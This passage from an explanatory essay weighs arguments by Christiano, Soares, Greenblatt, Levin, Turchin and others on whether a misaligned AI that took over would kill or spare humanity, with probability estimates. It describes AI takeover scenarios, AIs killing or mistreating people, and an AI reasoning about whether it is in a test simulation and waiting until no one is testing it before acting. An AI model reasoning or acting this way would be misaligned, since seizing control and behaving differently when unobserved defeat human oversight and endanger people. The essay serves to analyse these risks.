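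A single example is weak evidence, but Christiano gives other reasons. A mind with many messy preferences has many chances to end up with a kind one. Training would hardly select against a motive that takes almost no resources to satisfy. Developers also train AIs to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward the AIs for treating people well.

Yudkowsky has replied that human kindness results from many accidents of evolution, such as living among relatives and having to trade favours. Christiano thinks this supports his own side. If ten separate accidents all pushed humans towards kindness, other minds would presumably have accidents of their own, and it would be odd if none of them pushed the same way. He takes more seriously Yudkowsky's argument that training could eventually remove kindness from an AI if being kind often lowered its score. Evolution shaped human motives mostly before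 people were clever enough to reason their way around them, while developers go on training an AI as it becomes more capable.

Soares mainly doubts that slight caring would keep actual people alive. In *But why would the AI kill us* he says that an AI would keep humans only if it enjoyed having them around, as some people enjoy having horses, more than it enjoyed whatever puppets it could make from their atoms. In his later exchange with Christiano, he accepted that a trillionth of an AI's resources, used in exactly the right way, could give the people now alive a pleasant future. But he expects that any outcome that is good for humans will have a similar alternative that the AI likes better.

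The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* extends this argument. It argues that an AI that behaves nicely 95 per cent of the time is not necessarily 95 per cent nice, because there is no single scale from bad to good. An AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might repeat the same perfect day forever. Another might want to help "people" but count all animals as people, and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

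Christiano replied that someone who wants to help a creature will normally try something else if they see that it hates the help, and that not wanting to be killed is an obvious preference. In response, Soares became somewhat more willing to believe that a misaligned AI would keep existing people and warp them instead of killing them. He wasn't sure he would put the chance of their simply dying above 90 per cent.

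Christiano is more convincing about survival, because an AI could get a great deal wrong about what people want and still notice that they want to live. Soares is more convincing about everything beyond survival, since an AI could keep people alive in many ways they would dislike. Neither has shown that a misaligned AI would care at all. Christiano's reasons make near-certainty in either direction look unjustified, but they don't make kindness likely.

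### Could somebody else pay?

An AI that did not care about people might still spare them in exchange for something from someone who did. Redwood Research lists several parties that might make such a trade. The simplest example is aliens whom the AI meets later and who want humans alive. They would not have to offer much, because sparing people would take so few of the AI's resources.

A stranger possibility is acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other would want because each predicts that the other will reciprocate. If there are parallel branches of history in which humans solved the alignment problem, those humans might give a little of their universe to the kind of AI that spares its makers in branches like ours. For this to influence the AI, it would have to predict the gift and care about what happened in those other branches.

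The possibility of being in a simulation might also give an AI a reason to spare humanity. Turchin recounts a 2007 proposal by Rolf Nelson that if people ever build a friendly superintelligence, it could create copies of the hostile AIs that might have existed instead, put each one in a simulated world, and switch off those that destroyed the simulated humanity. A real hostile AI would then have to consider that it might be one of the copies. If it would gain a billionth of everything by killing people and lose everything by failing a test, even a two-in-a-billion chance of being tested is a reason to spare them.

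Such reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the reward would be infinite if God exists. It has the same weakness, because the AI might instead be in a simulation whose owners reward it for killing people. Turchin answers that the choice isn't symmetrical, because an AI can always spare people now and kill them later, but it can't undo killing them. He advises an AI that insists on killing people to freeze or scan their brains first. But an AI can also wait, find out more about its situation, and kill people once it is confident that nobody is testing it. Turchin estimates that his message to future AIs has about a 1 per cent chance of making an unsafe one safer.

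Soares finds it plausible that an AI would sell humans to aliens, but doubts that this would save the people now alive, because the AI could store scans of their brains and destroy their bodies. The aliens would also have to want humans in particular, when they could buy so many other things from the AI.

A commenter on the notes for Redwood Research estimated about a 1 per cent chance for an AI caring because of its training, 1 per cent for a deal with humans in other branches, and 5 to 10 per cent for aliens, for a total of no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motive, from any source, at 85 per cent.

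### Where Greenblatt's 50 per cent comes from

If misaligned AIs take over, Greenblatt expects about half of the people then alive to die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent (Redwood Research, 2025). He defines extinction as the takeover killing everyone within 300 years. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them into someone effectively different without their informed consent, but not if they agree to have their minds copied into a computer.

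He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that such a motive isn't enough. Together these imply a roughly 70 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68) that small motives save most people from industrial expansion.

The 20 per cent covers the exceptions mentioned earlier: impatience, industrial races and tiny priorities that an AI never acts on. An impatient AI that values next year's resources 10 per cent less than this year's would lose about 0.9 per cent of everything it values by waiting a month. That is about 500 million times the loss to a perfectly patient AI, and a slight motive to spare humanity would not outweigh it. Greenblatt notes, however, that most impatient AIs would also be less interested in taking over and more willing to make a deal with people.

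He then allows a 30 per cent chance that the AI has a much stronger motive and would give up more than a thousandth of its resources to spare humanity. This lowers the chance that its motives are too weak from 20 to about 15 per cent. The danger falls slightly further because some AIs might not want rapid industrial expansion at all. The table shows the remaining risk, along with two other causes of death.

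| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that actively want to kill or alter people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | Not given; 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover apply only if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. The three chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average, which adds 26 percentage points and brings expected deaths to about half of all people.

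A slight motive to spare humanity does little to reduce the risks in the last two rows. If an AI needed a pandemic to win, a preference worth a billionth of its resources would not stop it, because losing could mean losing everything. The argument that sparing humanity would take few resources therefore applies only to an AI that is already secure.

The total also depends heavily on the first number. With the commenter's 10 to 15 per cent in place of Greenblatt's 85 per cent, and the other numbers unchanged, small motives save people from industrial expansion in only about one case in ten.

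### Levin's two peaks

John Clark Levin thinks the death of half of humanity is one of the least likely outcomes. He gives a 29 per cent chance that superintelligence causes extinction or leaves only a tiny remnant in a kind of zoo, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills less than 1 per cent of people, which leaves 8 per cent for everything in between. These figures include futures in which AI doesn't take over. If it does, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die.

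One of Levin's reasons is that societies protect their members well until their defences fail, and then very badly. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic, but once they are overwhelmed, deaths can rise more than tenfold. An army can shield civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. Levin expects people either to stop a hostile AI early or to have no means left to stop it.

He also compares the possible outcomes to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share, because that requires a narrow range of speeds and angles. Similarly, a superintelligence would need a specific mixture of power and restraint to kill half of humanity. If it became powerful enough to kill everyone many times over, there is no obvious reason why it would stop halfway.

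The comparison is some evidence, but other disasters have ended before killing everyone. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population and then subsided. An AI might also stop once people could no longer threaten it, which could happen long before they were all dead.

Finally, Levin doubts that a rogue AI would weigh the resources needed to spare people against its share of distant galaxies. He says that when today's systems defy their users, they have usually lapsed into something like a hallucination or a malicious persona. A superintelligence might turn on humanity after a discovery in physics overturned its picture of the world, even if doing so harmed and endangered the AI itself. Irrationality could equally lead an AI to spare people, but it makes any estimate based on the few resources needed to spare them less trustworthy.

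The two estimates differ less than they seem to. Greenblatt's 50 per cent is an average, so it could combine many cases in which nearly everyone dies with many in which hardly anyone does. The estimates disagree mainly about takeovers with few deaths. Levin's 89 per cent fits his other figures if every takeover kills more than 1 per cent of people and the middle group loses about half, whereas Greenblatt allows that an AI might take over while killing almost nobody.

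None of these percentages is a measurement, because nobody has observed an AI takeover. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and Levin describes his as a brief sketch. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) similarly says there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. The numbers still help show where two people disagree, as the commenter's 10 to 15 per cent does.

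Freitas Groff's *AI Reference Classes* (2023) tried to rely less on intuition by collecting sets of events that might resemble an AI takeover or an extinction caused by AI. The exercise suggested that AI is much more likely to gain a degree of control over the world than to cause extinction. Choosing the comparisons still takes judgement, and Freitas Groff calls the exercise rough and non-academic.

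### Alive, but not in charge

If an AI left people the sunlight that reaches Earth and took the rest of the Sun's output, it would have more than 99.9999999 per cent of the total. People would be alive but would have lost control of nearly everything beyond Earth, and quite possibly of Earth too. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, expects a takeover to make the future much worse even if it doesn't cause extinction. He therefore doesn't think many people should change their plans based on whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10 per cent or 90.

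In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would consider it a tragedy on a cosmic scale if humanity ended up in a "terrarium" when it could have filled the stars with life. Turchin asks future AIs for only a millionth of their resources, and calculates that an AI in control of the galaxy would then give people the energy of 100,000 stars.

This is partly a disagreement about values. The difference between Greenblatt's estimate and Levin's will matter a great deal to someone who mainly wants their family to live, but may matter little to someone who mainly cares about the next billion years. Christiano cares about both, and thinks a takeover would be a serious and irreversible step, and probably a mistake, even if it killed nobody.

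Life under such an AI could also be precarious. A reader of Yudkowsky's post asked whether humans could run a society that respected dogs' property rights, and thought the dogs would soon lose everything in trades they didn't understand. People dealing with a superintelligence might need a guaranteed income to recover from their mistakes. Another reader replied that being a happy pet is better than being dead, and that plenty of people already live good lives without supporting themselves.

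An AI that spared humans might still treat them badly. One commenter complained that people who expect AIs to care slightly about humans rarely mention that this could turn out worse than death. Keeping people alive would take few resources, but that offers no protection against mistreatment, which could take just as few. Turchin observes that simulating kindness and simulating endless torture would take an AI about the same amount of computing.
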